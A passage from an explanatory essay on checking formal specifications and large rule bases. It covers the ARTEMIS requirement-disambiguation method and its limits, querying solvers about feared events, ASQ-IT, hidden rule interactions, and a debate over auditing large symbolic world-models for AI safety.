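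ARTEMIS looks for runs that divide the candidates roughly in half, much as Shapiro's debugger chose its questions, so 1,000 candidates need only about ten runs. It also works on one part at a time, which keeps the runs simple, with 3.33 variables on average.

Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 real requirements for a ventilator, an autopilot, robots and other systems. They counted a translation as successful if at least one of ten attempts matched a reading that experts considered plausible. ARTEMIS succeeded 1.57 times as often as the best earlier method with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1.43 times as often with GPT-4.1. It needed at most 11 questions per requirement, whereas an earlier system that compared candidates in pairs needed up to 93. The average reduction was smaller, a factor of 1.74, because most requirements had few candidates.

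A program, not a person, answered these questions. It accepted or rejected each run according to a specification that an expert had already written, so it never made a mistake. One wrong answer can make ARTEMIS permanently discard the correct candidate, and somebody who judges 95% of runs correctly would judge 11 without an error only about 57% of the time. The method also can't find a meaning that is missing from its list of candidates. For 14% of the requirements, the language model produced no plausible version within 1,000 attempts, and Mendoza and colleagues added the experts' versions before they counted the questions.

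*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method for people who have no written requirement. In its example, the user accepts a run in which a robot picks something up and then delivers it, and rejects one in which both happen at once. The program proposes the rule that every pickup needs a later delivery. It then shows the user a run with two pickups followed by one delivery, which the rule allows. The user rejects this run, so the rule is wrong.

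Judging runs looks easier than judging formulas, but it needs its own test with real users. People in the flag experiments failed mostly because they didn't think of the losing route. In these systems a program finds the revealing case for them, so they may do better.

### Asking the solver

When people know what worries them, they can ask about it directly. Engineers wrote formal specifications for this purpose long before anyone offered them as explanations. For the made-up flag specification, the obvious question is whether the robot can ever touch a red player. The solver adds the feared event to the specification:

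`F[0,30] touching-red`

The solver then searches for a run that satisfies both. If none exists, the specification rules the event out. Here the solver would return something like the collision at step 25, and a person would only need to look at that run.

A model checker could have settled the cases that the participants couldn't, because the rules of the game were exact. But Hurley and colleagues point out that their easily programmed goal stood in for goals that are hard to formalise, such as watching out for nearby cyclists. A query is useful only to the extent that its formula captures the reviewer's concern, and writing that formula brings back all the problems of translation. The query also covers only the properties the reviewer thinks to include, so one who checks for collisions but forgets the time limit won't learn whether the robot arrives late.

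Menus can make logical forms easier to write. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, which lets people with no training in logic ask about an AI agent's behaviour. In pilot studies, free-text questions were often too ambiguous for a formal system, so users of the final version fill in a fixed pattern from drop-down lists.

If a prover matches symbols by similarity, a query gives less assurance, because the next situation may bring new embeddings.

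### Thousands of rules at once

Queries become more important as a rule base grows, because understanding each rule isn't the same as foreseeing what they do together. Suppose that a company has three rules:

- Employees who work nights get a bonus.
- Anyone who gets a bonus moves to the upper pay band.
- Nobody in the upper pay band gets a housing allowance.

Each rule is easy to read and perhaps reasonable. Together they mean that an employee who agrees to work nights loses the housing allowance, which may be worth more than the bonus. A careful reader will see this if the three rules are on one page, but probably nobody will if they are rules 212, 1,840 and 5,077. Thirty yes-or-no conditions are enough to distinguish more than a billion kinds of employee, and the maintainers of XCON had thousands of rules to track. A solver can find the problem in either case if somebody thinks to ask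 whether working nights can cost anyone an allowance.

Some people who work on AI safety hope for a far larger symbolic model of the world, powerful enough to help solve the field's hardest problems. They accept that reading it would be a huge job, but a familiar kind of job, like understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

Sceptics reply with Shane Legg's 2006 theorem that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself. Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that produces something. For any predictor, someone could write a program that runs it and always outputs the opposite of what it predicts. This program is barely longer than the predictor, and the predictor gets every item wrong. So no short program can learn to predict everything, and a more powerful world-model has to be longer.

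Optimists reply that a long logical form can still be organized well enough for people to understand. Wikipedia is far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but people use it easily because its structure helps them find the article they need. If the world divides into parts that people can understand separately, a good model of it could be divided that way too.

That is a fair answer to the theorem, which limits how short a predictor can be but not how it is arranged. (Byrnes's worry about programs with a trillion parts was also about size.) But auditing a rule base is harder than finding an article, because one rule can change the effect of another. The training department's rule about new contracts took away the night-shift bonus, whereas an error in Wikipedia's article on tetracycline doesn't alter its article on tenancy law. To learn whether a world-model could reach some dangerous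 conclusion, people would need to know about every part that can affect that conclusion. This might be manageable if the parts interact only at a few known points. With exact matching, a program can trace those connections, so people could find out whether a model has such a structure before they tried to read it.
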